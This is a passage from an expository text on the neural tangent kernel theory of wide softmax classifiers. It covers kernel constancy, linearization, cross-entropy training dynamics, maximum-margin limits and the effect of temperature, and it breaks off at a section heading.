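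The recursion for the limiting kernel depends on the activation function, the depth and the scale of the weights, but not on the labels. The similarity it assigns to two inputs is therefore set before training begins and does not depend on the task.

### Why different classes stop interacting

The recursion describes the kernel that links a logit at x to the same logit at x′. For two different logits, j and l, only the earlier layers matter, as the previous section explained. They contribute

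(c/m) Σᵢ w_ji w_li σ′(hᵢ(x)) σ′(hᵢ(x′)) Θ(x, x′)

where Θ is again the kernel of the last hidden layer. Squares of weights have now become products of two independent weights. These products are positive as often as negative, so their average shrinks toward zero as 1/√m. The same argument applies to two units in a hidden layer, which is why the cross terms dropped out of the recursion.

In the limit, the K-by-K block for each pair of inputs is a single number times the identity matrix. A kernel with this property is *class-diagonal*. From here on, Θ(x, x′) stands for that number when the kernel is class-diagonal.

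The ReLU example with one hidden layer shows how quickly the off-diagonal entries shrink. Take the block for an input with itself, which converges to 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Calculating the variance of the sums above gives these typical values:

| Width m | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 ± 0.35 | 0 ± 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 2 ± 0.035 | 0 ± 0.014 |

With a class-diagonal kernel, the equation for the logits becomes

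dz_j(x)/dt = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) r_ij

where r_ij is the prediction error on class j of training example i. An error on one class moves only that class's logit. The classes still affect one another through softmax, because the error on each class depends on all the logits. Since the errors for each example sum to zero, the average of the K logits at any input stays at its starting value.

The cancellation depends on the output weights being independent. Random initialization guarantees this, but training does not preserve it in a network of ordinary width. This is one reason a practical classifier can have large off-diagonal entries.

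### Why the kernel barely moves during training

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain the near-constant kernel by comparing the network's first and second derivatives. Their simplest case has one number x as input and one output:

f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ, which start as standard normal draws. Each output weight vᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1. The activation function is smooth, such as tanh.

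The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ σ′(wᵢx) x/√m. Each derivative is tiny when m is large, but there are m of them, and the kernel adds their squares:

Θ̂(x, x) = (x²/m) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx)²

The squared length of the gradient is an average, so it stays of order 1 as the network gets wider. For tanh and x = 1, it is about 0.46, so the gradient's length is √0.46 ≈ 0.68.

The second derivatives form a matrix called the *Hessian*. Each weight wᵢ affects only its own hidden unit, so the mixed second derivatives are zero and the matrix is diagonal, with entries

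vᵢ σ″(wᵢx) x²/√m

The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Hessian is diagonal, so its norm is its largest entry in absolute value, which falls as 1/√m. For tanh and x = 1, the norm is at most 0.77/√m, which is 0.077 at width 100 and 0.0077 at width 10,000. Unlike the gradient's length, which combines contributions from all m units, the Hessian's norm depends only on the unit with the largest entry.

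If the weights move a distance R, the gradient changes by at most R times the norm of the Hessian. In the tanh example the gradient is never longer than 1, so the kernel changes by at most 2 × R × 0.77/√m. With R = 3 and m = 10,000 hidden units, this limit is 0.046, a tenth of the kernel's value. With a million hidden units, it is a hundredth of the kernel's value.

A small Hessian also means that the network is close to linear in its weights. Liu and colleagues prove that a model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is exactly linear in its weights. A wide network therefore behaves like the *linearized network*

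z_lin(x) = z₀(x) + J₀(x)(θ − θ₀)

where z₀ and J₀ are the logits and their derivatives at the starting weights θ₀. The linearized network is still a nonlinear function of the input x, because J₀(x) is.

### How far the weights move

When a wide network trains, each weight moves by only about 1/√m, but the whole weight vector moves by order 1. Researchers sometimes explain the constant kernel by saying that the weights hardly move, which is true only of the individual weights. For example, to raise the tanh network's output at x = 1 by 1, the shortest move in the linear approximation has length 1/0.68, about 1.47, at any width. Spread over 10,000 weights, that is about 0.015 per weight, compared with starting values of typical size 1.

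No increase in width can make that distance vanish. Liu and colleagues show that the weights must move at least as far as the gap between the initial output and the target, divided by the greatest length that the gradient can have. The departure from linearity depends on this total distance, not on the movement of single weights. A network can be close to linear over a distance of order 1 only because its curvature falls. (Multiplying the outputs by a large constant can also keep the kernel nearly fixed, by a different mechanism that a later section covers.)

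The argument carries over to deeper networks, where the gradient's size depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden units, and the Hessian's size depends on that vector's largest entry. In the one-layer example, every entry is +1/√m or −1/√m, so the length is 1 and the largest entry is 1/√m. For any fixed radius R, Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the random starting weights, the Hessian norm falls as 1/√m everywhere within distance R of those weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Plenk and colleagues show one way a logarithm can enter. If the output weights are normal draws rather than ±1, the Hessian norm involves the largest of m such draws, which grows as √(log m).

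The result also covers convolutional networks, where the width is the number of channels, and residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output. In each case m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result fails if even one hidden layer is narrow. Liu and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers and a middle layer of width 1, and prove that its Hessian norm stays above a positive constant however wide the other two are. They also trained networks whose outer hidden layers had 10,000 units and whose middle layer had between 3 and 1,000. The change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

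A nearly constant kernel within distance R is useful only if training stays within that distance. With squared error, a fixed radius contains the whole training path. For other losses, Jacot and colleagues prove only that the kernel stays at its limit up to time T if the size of the error, summed from time 0 to T, remains bounded as the width grows. They check this condition for squared error, but it also holds for cross-entropy. The prediction error on an example is never longer than √2, so the accumulated error is at most √2 × T at any width. For any fixed amount of training, a wide enough classifier therefore has a nearly constant logit kernel, even with one-hot targets. T must be fixed before the width grows. Yu and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy, the kernel does not stay close to its limit when the width is fixed and training time is unlimited.

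### Where to put softmax

The argument so far needs a linear last layer. Suppose the network instead passes its output f through a nonlinear function φ, so that it outputs φ(f). By the chain rule, its gradient is φ′(f) times the gradient of f, and its kernel at an input x with itself is

Θ̃(x, x) = φ′(f(x))² Θ̂(x, x)

In a wide network Θ̂ hardly changes. But f has to change by order 1 for the network to learn anything, and φ′(f) changes with it. With two classes, φ is the logistic function and φ′(f) = p(1 − p). If training takes p from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor φ′(f)² drops from 0.0625 to 0.0081. The kernel becomes nearly eight times smaller, at any width. The Hessian shows the same problem. For φ(f) it is

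φ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + φ′(f) H

where H is the Hessian of f. The second term vanishes as the width grows, but the first has norm |φ″(f)| times the squared length of the gradient, which does not.

With K classes, the softmax Jacobian A(x) plays the part of φ′, once for each input:

Θ̃(x, x′) = A(x) Θ̂(x, x′) A(x′)

With three classes and a logit kernel of 2 times the identity, the first diagonal entry of Θ̃(x, x) is 0.148 when all classes are equally likely. When the probabilities are (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the entry is 0.0003, about 500 times smaller, although the logit kernel is the same.

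Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 points on a line, drawn from three classes centred at −10, 0 and 10. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 30 to a million ReLU units, using cross-entropy, until the loss fell below 0.0001. In each run they measured the kernels of both the logits and the softmax outputs, so the weight movements were the same for both. The logit kernel changed less as the width grew, while the softmax kernel changed substantially at every width. Small weight movements therefore cannot explain why a kernel stays constant, since the same movements changed the softmax kernel but left the logit kernel nearly constant in wide networks.

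Training can succeed even when the kernel changes. For squared error, Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges quickly in a wide network with a nonlinear output if the slope of φ stays above some positive constant. The logistic function does not meet this condition, because its slope approaches zero as the prediction becomes confident.

Plenk and colleagues count softmax as part of the loss. This doesn't change how the network trains, but it moves the softmax Jacobian, which varies with the predictions, out of the kernel and leaves a part that stays nearly constant. When they repeated Liu and colleagues' one-dimensional problem with three classes, the kernel of the logits stayed constant during training but the kernel of the softmax outputs did not. The problem is tiny, so the comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't show how wide a network needs to be on realistic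 data. Elsewhere, Plenk and colleagues use label smoothing and a penalty on weight movement to keep the logits bounded, but these do not make the kernel of the softmax outputs constant.

In a wide network, a linear approximation is accurate for the logits but can fail for the probabilities. Suppose training raises a two-class network's logit on some input from 0 to 3, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.953. Linearizing the probability gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.25, which is not a valid probability. Linearizing the logit and then applying softmax gives nearly the right answer. The error in the probabilities is at most half the error in the logits, because the softmax Jacobian multiplies a vector's length by at most 1/2.

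### How the kernel depends on width in experiments

Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and measured how much the weights and the kernel changed at different widths. In a separate experiment with random inputs, they compared the kernel at initialization with its infinite-width limit. The results scaled roughly as follows:

| Quantity | Dependence on width |
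|---|---|
| relative change in the first and last weight matrices | 1/√m |
| relative change in the weight matrices between hidden layers | 1/m |
| relative change in the kernel during training | close to 1/m |
| gap between the kernel at initialization and its limit | 1/√m |

The first two rows fit the earlier argument about distance. If each matrix moves by order 1 in total, its relative change depends on its initial length. The first and last matrices have a number of entries proportional to m, so their lengths are proportional to √m. A matrix between two hidden layers has m² entries, so its length is about m.

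The last two rows matter more for predicting training. Making a network four times wider cuts the kernel's drift during training to about a quarter, but only halves the gap that random starting weights create between the initial and limiting kernels. The drift is therefore the smaller error in a wide but finite network. This explains why Lee and colleagues got better predictions from the empirical kernel at initialization, Θ̂₀, than from the limiting kernel Θ. The empirical kernel already includes the effect of the network's random starting weights.

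The formal theorem covers only squared error and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. It bounds both the change in the kernel and the gap between the network's outputs and those of the linearized network by a constant times 1/√m throughout training. The measured drift of the kernel is smaller than this bound.

For cross-entropy, Lee and colleagues wrote down the equation for the linearized network and solved it numerically, but did not prove a matching theorem. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of width 2,048 and its linearization on 50,000 MNIST images with cross-entropy, and the two behaved similarly. This supports the linear approximation for a classifier over an ordinary amount of training, though the architecture was simple and the dataset was easy.

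### What the result assumes

The fixed-kernel description of a classifier relies on six conditions.

- Every hidden layer is very wide. How wide depends on the data. In Lee and colleagues' proof, the sufficient width grows as the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, so halving that eigenvalue multiplies the width by 16. This is a worst-case guarantee, and smaller networks may do well enough.
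- The network uses the NTK parameterization, or the standard one with a learning rate proportional to 1/m. Dividing the output by m instead of √m gives a different limit. The gradient's length then falls as 1/√m, so the weights have to move a total distance of about √m, or order 1 each, and the hidden units change substantially.
- The last layer is linear, and softmax belongs to the loss.
- The dataset is finite and stays the same size as the width grows. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gap between a network and its linearization grew with the size of the dataset, and a wider network could make up for it.
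- The learning rate is small. For squared error, Lee and colleagues' theorem requires η to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The two inputs in the ReLU example, with one hidden layer, have a kernel matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.058 and 2.942, so the threshold is 0.5.
- The weights stay within a bounded distance of their starting values, whatever the width. With cross-entropy and one-hot targets, this fails if training continues forever.

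Most of the proofs also assume a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. This seems to be a limitation of the proofs more than of the networks. Jacot et al. suspect that their results hold without the assumption, and Lee et al. and Liu et al. found the expected dependence on width in experiments with ReLU networks.

Convergence proofs usually also require the limiting kernel to be positive definite. Jacot and colleagues proved this for inputs of length 1 in networks with at least one hidden layer and any non-polynomial activation function with a bounded slope. Yu and colleagues extended the result to inputs of varying length for fully connected and residual networks with ReLU units.

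## The whole course of training when the kernel is fixed

If the kernel stays fixed, the logits evolve without further reference to the weights, so computing the kernel once at initialization is enough, as *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* points out for the linearized network. This section assumes that Θ is constant and class-diagonal and follows training from the first step to the limit of infinite time. It covers squared error first because squared error has an exact solution, which makes it easier to see what softmax changes.

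### Squared error has an exact solution

Let G be the N-by-N kernel matrix of the training inputs, with entries G_ij = Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Because the kernel is class-diagonal, each class is a separate problem under squared error. For one class, let z and y be the vectors of logits and targets at the N training inputs. The error is r = y − z, so

dr/dt = −ηG r

and the solution is

r(t) = exp(−ηGt) r(0)

The matrix exponential is easiest to understand through the eigenvectors of G. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training inputs that G rescales without changing its shape. A pattern with eigenvalue μ shrinks by the factor exp(−ημt). Any starting error is a sum of these patterns, and each one decays independently at its own rate.

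The previous section's two inputs, 60 degrees apart, have a kernel matrix with eigenvalues 2.942 and 1.058 for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The larger eigenvalue belongs to the pattern (1, 1), an equal error on both inputs, and the smaller to the pattern (1, −1), errors of equal size and opposite sign. If the logits start at zero and η = 0.1, 5% of the error remains at t = 10 when both targets are 1, and 35% remains when the targets are 1 and −1. Similar inputs are easier to fit when they share a target, because the update from each one also reduces the error on the other.

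With discrete steps, each step multiplies a pattern by 1 − ημ. At a learning rate of 0.5, the threshold in the theorem of Lee and colleagues, the factors are −0.471 and 0.471, so both patterns shrink equally fast, but the first flips sign at every step.

The solution also covers inputs outside the training set. For any x,

z(x, t) = z(x, 0) + Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) aᵢ(t), where a(t) = G⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηGt)) r(0)

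As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the weights settle at G⁻¹r(0). The network's output is then its starting output z(x, 0) plus ordinary kernel regression on its starting errors. Because z(x, 0) is random, networks with the same kernel agree on the training inputs at the end of training but can still disagree elsewhere. The formula also predicts the size of this disagreement. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units and different random starting weights, on 128 inputs and measured their outputs at points between two training inputs. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the formula throughout training.

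### Why cross-entropy has no such formula

With cross-entropy, the error is r = y − p, and it depends on the logits through softmax. Stack the errors for all examples and classes into one vector, and let A be the matrix with the softmax Jacobian of each training example along its diagonal. A change in the logits changes the probabilities by A times as much, so

dr/dt = −ηA Θ r

where Θ here is the full kernel matrix with NK rows. This looks like the equation for squared error, but A depends on the current probabilities. The matrix in front of r therefore changes as the model learns, and the exponential solution needs that matrix to be constant. Softmax also ties the classes together, so the K separate problems become one.

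*Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) derives an equation of the same form for softmax and two alternatives, and notes that the equation generally has no analytic solution. Lee and colleagues use a standard solver. It starts from the initial logits, computes the errors, multiplies them by the kernel matrix to get the direction of change, moves the logits a little in that direction and repeats.

*Speeding Up Entmax* also describes the solution as converging to a point where the kernel-weighted errors are zero. If the kernel matrix is positive definite, the errors themselves must be zero at that point, which never happens with softmax and one-hot targets. Entmax, an alternative to softmax, can output exact zeros and ones, so its logits can stop at finite values.

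As the previous section showed, when the kernel is class-diagonal, the sum of the K logits at any input, including test inputs, stays constant during training. This holds even without a solution for the logits themselves. In a three-class problem, if the correct logit rises by 2, the other two must fall by a total of 2. Training can therefore change only the differences between logits.

### The errors add up to weights on the training examples

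Integrating the equation for the logits from time 0 to t gives

z_j(x, t) = z_j(x, 0) + Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) a_ij(t), where a_ij(t) = η ∫₀ᵗ r_ij(s) ds

The weight a_ij is the model's accumulated error on class j of training example i. These N × K weights, the kernel and the starting logits determine the model's prediction at every input.

With one-hot labels, the error on the correct class is always positive and the errors on the other classes are always negative. So the weight on an example's correct class only grows and its other weights only fall, while the K weights add up to zero. An example ends up with little weight if the model classifies it confidently after a few steps, and with much more if the model stays uncertain about it for a long time, perhaps because similar inputs have other labels. Under squared error, an individual error can change sign, so an example's weight can rise and then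 fall.

*Kernel logistic regression* is a classification method that uses cross-entropy to train a model whose logits are weighted sums of a fixed kernel's values. In the kernel regime, training a wide classifier amounts to fitting such a model, added to the random function that the network computes at initialization.

Kernel logistic regression usually comes with a penalty on the size of the solution. For a network, the matching penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values, which adds a pull of −ηλ(z(x) − z(x, 0)) to the equation for the logits. Training stops when the pull balances the push from the errors. Setting the two equal gives the result of Plenk and colleagues for the trained model:

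z(x) = z(x, 0) + (1/λ) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

With the penalty, the weight on an example is its remaining error divided by λ, whereas without it the weight depends on the example's errors throughout training.

### Learning slows as confidence grows

Although there is no formula for the whole path, the speed of learning at any given moment has a simple description. Suppose two copies of the model have slightly different logits on the training set, with a small gap δ between them. A gap of δ in the logits makes a gap of about −Aδ in the errors, so

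dδ/dt ≈ −ηΘA δ

Under squared error, the same equation holds without A. For a softmax classifier, the eigenvalues of ΘA therefore replace those of Θ, and the eigenvalues of ΘA shrink as the model becomes confident.

The speed of the logits, dz/dt, obeys the same equation exactly, because with a fixed kernel it changes only when the errors change. Agarwala and colleagues derive this as one of two parts of a more general formula for the acceleration of the logits. The other part comes from changes in the kernel and is zero here.

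With two classes and a single logit f, the Jacobian is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A pattern of errors that decays at rate ημ under squared error decays at a quarter of that rate if the model gives every example a 50% probability for each class, and at about a hundredth if it gives one class 99%.

The model is usually more confident on some examples than on others. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the eigenvalues of ΘA are 0.736 and 0.265 when both have p = 0.5. If the first input reaches p = 0.99 while the second stays at 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.505 and 0.015. The model can still adjust its answer on the second input at a reasonable speed, but its answer on the first barely changes.

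Label smoothing limits this slowdown. If the target probability is 0.95, the logit converges to log 19, about 2.94, where p(1 − p) is 0.0475. The error eventually decays exponentially, at about a twentieth of the rate for squared error. Plenk and colleagues prove exponential decay of the excess loss for any targets that put some probability on every class. With one-hot targets, the Jacobian and the decay rate both keep shrinking toward zero.

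### One example, solved exactly

The simplest one-hot case does have a solution. Take two classes, a single logit f and one training example from the class whose probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The error is 1 − p, which equals 1/(1 + eᶠ). Writing k = ηΘ(x, x) for the strength of the push, the equation becomes

df/dt = k/(1 + eᶠ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + eᶠ and integrating from f = 0 gives

f + eᶠ = kt + 1

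Once f is larger than 2 or so, eᶠ is much larger than f, and f is close to log(kt). Squared error makes a useful comparison. With the same k, a starting logit of 0 and a target of 1, its error is exp(−kt). For k = 1:

| Time t | Logit f | Probability of the correct class | Error, cross-entropy | Error, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 0.102 | 0.000045 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
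| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.001 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

Under cross-entropy, the logit keeps growing throughout training, but each further unit takes e times as much training as the one before. Training ten times as long therefore adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the logit and removes about nine tenths of the remaining error. Under squared error, the model fits its targets almost at once and then stops changing.

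If the logit starts at f₀ instead of 0, the right-hand side becomes kt + f₀ + exp(f₀). A model that starts confidently wrong, with f₀ = −6, takes 7 units of time to reach f = 0. The logit covers most of that distance at a nearly constant speed, because the error stays close to 1 until the logit approaches zero. The slow logarithmic phase begins only after the example is classified correctly.

The result for K classes is similar. Start with equal logits and let g be the gap between the correct logit and each of the others. Then

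(K − 1)g + e^g = kKt + 1

so the gap also grows like log t.

Two training inputs with equal kernel strength also follow the one-example formula, with k equal to η times an eigenvalue of their kernel matrix. For the inputs at 60 degrees, with η = 0.1 and starting logits of zero, both logits reach 3.30 by t = 100 if the inputs share a label. If they have opposite labels, the logits reach 2.23 and −2.23. Late in training, the logits in the two cases differ in size by log(2.942/1.058), about 1.02, however long training continues. With squared error, the kernel's eigenvalues change the speed of convergence by a large factor, but late in training with cross-entropy they only shift the logits by a constant.

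The accumulated errors, which are the weights on the kernel values, follow from the logits. With opposite labels, the weights at t = 100 are 2.11 and −2.11, since 2.23/1.058 is about 2.11. Suppose a test input has kernel values of 1.5 and 1.0 with the two training inputs and a starting logit of zero. Its logit is then 1.5 × 2.11 − 1.0 × 2.11 = 1.06, so the model gives it a probability of 0.74 for the first input's class. Under squared error with targets 1 and −1, the weights would have settled at 0.945 and −0.945. Under cross-entropy they keep growing, so the prediction at the test input becomes more confident without any new data.

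### The long-run limit is a maximum-margin classifier

If the logits grow forever, they have no limit, but their direction can have one. Multiplying a two-class logit function by a positive constant changes its confidence but not which class it prefers at any input. We therefore want to know which function the logits become proportional to.

The data must first be separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. For the fixed-kernel model, this holds whenever the kernel matrix is positive definite, even if the labels are random, because the weights can then be chosen to produce any logits on the training inputs.

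Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered the question for linear classifiers. Let f(x) = w·x, and let sᵢ be the label of example i, written as +1 or −1. Gradient descent with a small enough step size gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies sᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for all i. This ŵ defines the *maximum-margin classifier*, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. It is the linear boundary through the origin that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss function never mentions this distance, and the limit does not depend on the starting weights.

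The reason is the exponential tail of softmax. When an example is far on the correct side of the boundary, its error is approximately exp(−margin). The examples nearest the boundary, called *support vectors*, have margins that grow like log t, so their errors fall like 1/t and add up without limit. An example twice as far from the boundary has an error that falls like 1/t². Between t = 1,000 and t = 10,000, the integral of 1/t is 2.3, whereas the integral of 1/t² is 0.0009. Late in training, the support vectors therefore supply nearly all of the new weight, and the solution becomes proportional to a combination of them alone. Each example's weight is its accumulated error, so every example keeps some weight, but only the support vectors' weights grow without limit.

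The same theorem covers the linearized network, with the weight gradients at initialization in place of the inputs. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) states the result for a model that is linear in fixed features Φ(x). The linearized network also has a starting output, which the theorem's model lacks. But when the kernel matrix is positive definite, some shift of the weights reproduces the starting outputs at all the training inputs. On the training set, adding the starting output is then equivalent to starting from different weights, and the theorem allows any starting weights.

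In kernel terms, the limit is a function g(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ). Its squared norm is

‖g‖² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢ cⱼ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

which is the squared length of the shortest weight change that produces g. The logits become proportional to the function with the smallest norm that satisfies sᵢ g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training input. The margin is 1/‖g‖. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, it is 1.21 if they share a label and 0.73 if they have opposite labels. Separating similar inputs takes a larger change in the weights.

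For more than two classes, Soudry and colleagues prove a softmax version, in which the limit minimizes the total squared length of the class weight vectors, subject to the correct logit exceeding every other logit by at least 1. Each class has its own weight vector in the proof, as it does with a class-diagonal kernel.

#### How slowly the limit arrives

The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction closes only like 1/log t. Halving the gap requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. By then the loss may be too small to notice. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) gives the same rates for constant step sizes well above the usual stability limit. Faster convergence requires step sizes that grow to compensate for the shrinking gradient. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018),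 in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a rate of log t/√t for such steps with the exponential loss.

The slow rate applies to the last part of the approach, and the direction can be roughly right much sooner. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) simulated linear classifiers with the exponential loss and found that the angle to the maximum-margin direction levelled off long before the weights stopped growing noticeably. The accompanying theorem guarantees only a rough match. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is γ, the guaranteed cosine between the two directions is around √γ, which is 0.2 for a margin of 0.04. Bao also shows that the loss at time t of gradient flow lies between 1/(1/L₀ + t) and 1/(1/L₀ + γ²t), where L₀ is the starting loss, so a small margin can delay the fall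 in the loss by a factor of up to 1/γ².

Logarithmic growth has a practical side effect. If the maximum-margin function misclassifies a validation input, the logits there grow in the wrong direction, and the loss on that input rises like log t. The total validation loss can then rise while the number of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

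| Passes through the data | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network was neither linear nor in the kernel regime, so the theorem does not apply, but the pattern is the one the theorem predicts for linear models.

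The limit also depends on the optimizer. In a two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues multiplied one input coordinate by 20 and ran Adam for two million passes through the data. Adam separated the classes but did not reach the maximum-margin solution that gradient descent approaches. This fits the earlier point that Adam's scaling of individual weights changes the kernel.

#### Wide networks outside the kernel regime

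Wide networks can also approach a maximum-margin classifier when their kernel changes, but the margin is then defined by a different norm. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer whose output is divided by the width m instead of √m, so the hidden units move substantially. If only the output layer trains, the hidden features stay fixed and gradient descent solves a kernel support vector machine. If both layers train and the direction of the solution converges, the limit is the maximum-margin classifier for the *variation norm*, which does not come from any kernel.

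Roughly, the kernel norm measures how large the weights must be when a function is spread over a fixed, random collection of hidden units, while the variation norm allows the weight to be concentrated on a few useful units. When the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, the margin in the variation norm can therefore stay large however many irrelevant dimensions the input has, but the kernel margin has no such guarantee. Chizat and Bach do not show how long training takes to reach the variation-norm margin, and they leave open whether the direction always converges.

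Yu and colleagues proved that the kernel of a fixed-width network eventually drifts under cross-entropy, so the network need not end up at the fixed-kernel limit.

### How closely real classifiers follow the fixed-kernel model

In the cross-entropy comparison on 50,000 MNIST images mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues trained both the network and its linearization in batches of 64, with a learning rate of 1.0 and momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step into the next. They updated the linearized network's weights directly instead of solving the equation for the logits, which allowed small batches and avoided storing the kernel matrix. The two models also had similar loss curves and similar values for all ten logits of a randomly chosen image.

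They also found that the agreement can get worse late in training. Some logits kept growing, as the theory predicts, whereas under squared error they settled at their targets. In a separate experiment, they trained tanh networks of different widths on two CIFAR-10 classes. The narrower networks departed from their linearizations before the logits began growing steadily, and the gap was large late in training. In the wider networks, the gap opened later.

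The one-example formula helps explain why an error in the kernel matters more under cross-entropy than under squared error. Suppose the true value of k is 1.1 and the linearized model uses 1.0. Under squared error, both models approach the same target, and by t = 10 their outputs differ by only 0.00003. Under cross-entropy, the logits differ by about 0.1 at t = 10 and by almost the same amount at t = 1,000, because the term that would close the gap contains p(1 − p) and has shrunk to nearly zero.

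With many training examples the gap can grow. Two slightly different kernels have slightly different maximum-margin functions, and log t multiplies the difference between them. The gap hardly affects the probabilities on the training examples. For instance, at t = 1,000 in the one-example case, a gap of 0.1 in the logit changes the probability by about 0.0001. It matters more for test inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the same gap changes the probability by about 0.025.

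## How temperature and output scale decide how long the approximation lasts

Making a network wider delays its departure from the linearized network. Multiplying its logits by a large constant before softmax has a similar effect at any width. The constant is the *inverse temperature* β, and the probabilities become

p = softmax(βz)

The temperature is 1/β. A large β turns small differences between logits into confident predictions, while a small β keeps the probabilities close to uniform. Practitioners usually leave β at 1 during training and adjust it afterwards, if at all, to correct a model's confidence. In 2020, Agarwala and colleagues studied the effect of applying β from the first step of training.

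### One curve for every temperature

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is now −βr, so the equation for the logits gains a factor of β:

dz(x)/dt = ηβ Σᵢ Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

The errors depend on the scaled logits Z = βz. Multiplying both sides by β gives

dZ(x)/dt = ηβ² Σᵢ Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

If the kernel is fixed, η and β matter only through the product ηβ², which Agarwala and colleagues call the effective learning rate. For example, a network with η = 1 and β = 0.1 follows the same path as one with η = 0.01 and β = 1 if they have the same kernel and the same starting Z. In the experiments, the learning curves of networks with different β coincided early in training when plotted against ηβ²t. The curves later diverged, starting with those of the networks with the smallest β.

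The equation for the weights, dθ/dt = ηβ Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀrᵢ, contains only one factor of β. To raise a scaled logit by 1, training must raise the logit itself by 1/β, so the weights must move a distance roughly proportional to 1/β. When β is small, the weights therefore move further from their starting point, and the linear approximation becomes less accurate.

### When the logits move and when the kernel moves

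Near the start of training, the scaled logits on the training set change by

Z(t) − Z(0) ≈ ηβ² t Θ̂ r(0)

where Θ̂ is the full kernel matrix and r(0) holds the errors for all examples and classes. This change becomes as large as the starting logits at the time

τ_z = ‖Z(0)‖ / (ηβ² ‖Θ̂ r(0)‖)

The length of the errors depends only weakly on the size of the logits. With ten classes and tiny logits, every probability is 0.1 and each error has length 0.95. With huge logits, the network puts nearly all the probability on one class, chosen more or less at random, and the root-mean-square error length is 1.34. So τ_z is roughly proportional to ‖Z(0)‖/(ηβ²), and networks with smaller starting logits begin to learn sooner. When Agarwala and colleagues divided time by τ_z, the early accuracy curves for different starting logits collapsed onto one another.

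τ_z measures change relative to the starting logits. If those are close to zero, τ_z is close to zero too, although the probabilities still need Z to change by about 1, which takes a time of order 1/(ηβ²).

The effect of the changing kernel first appears in the second derivative:

d²Z/dt² = ηβ² (Θ̂ dr/dt + (dΘ̂/dt) r)

The first term is the slowdown from the previous section. The second comes from the kernel, which changes only because the weights move, and they move at a speed proportional to ηβ, so the second term is proportional to ηβ² × ηβ = η²β³. Dividing the speed of the logits, which is proportional to ηβ², by this term gives the time at which the kernel's change begins to matter:

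τ_nl ∝ 1/(ηβ) = β/(ηβ²)

Measuring the linear phase in training steps can mislead. At a fixed learning rate, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 makes the kernel take ten times as many steps to change, but the probabilities take about a hundred times as many. The linear phase therefore lasts for more steps, but the kernel has changed a great deal by the time the network has learned anything. A large β has the opposite effect and can keep the network near its linearization throughout training.

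The two-weight network from earlier illustrates the size of the effect. If we start it at a = b = 1 and subtract its starting output, the logit is f = ab − 1. The two weights stay equal under gradient flow, so the kernel a² + b² equals 2 + 2f. With one training example and two classes, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.88 requires a scaled logit of 2.

| β | Logit f needed | Kernel at the end | Time needed, in units of 1/(ηβ²) |
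|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 42 | 0.47 |
| any, with the kernel fixed at 2 | 2/β | 2 | 4.19 |

The fixed-kernel prediction of the training time is off by about 12% at β = 10 and nine times too long at β = 0.1.

### Training real classifiers at different temperatures

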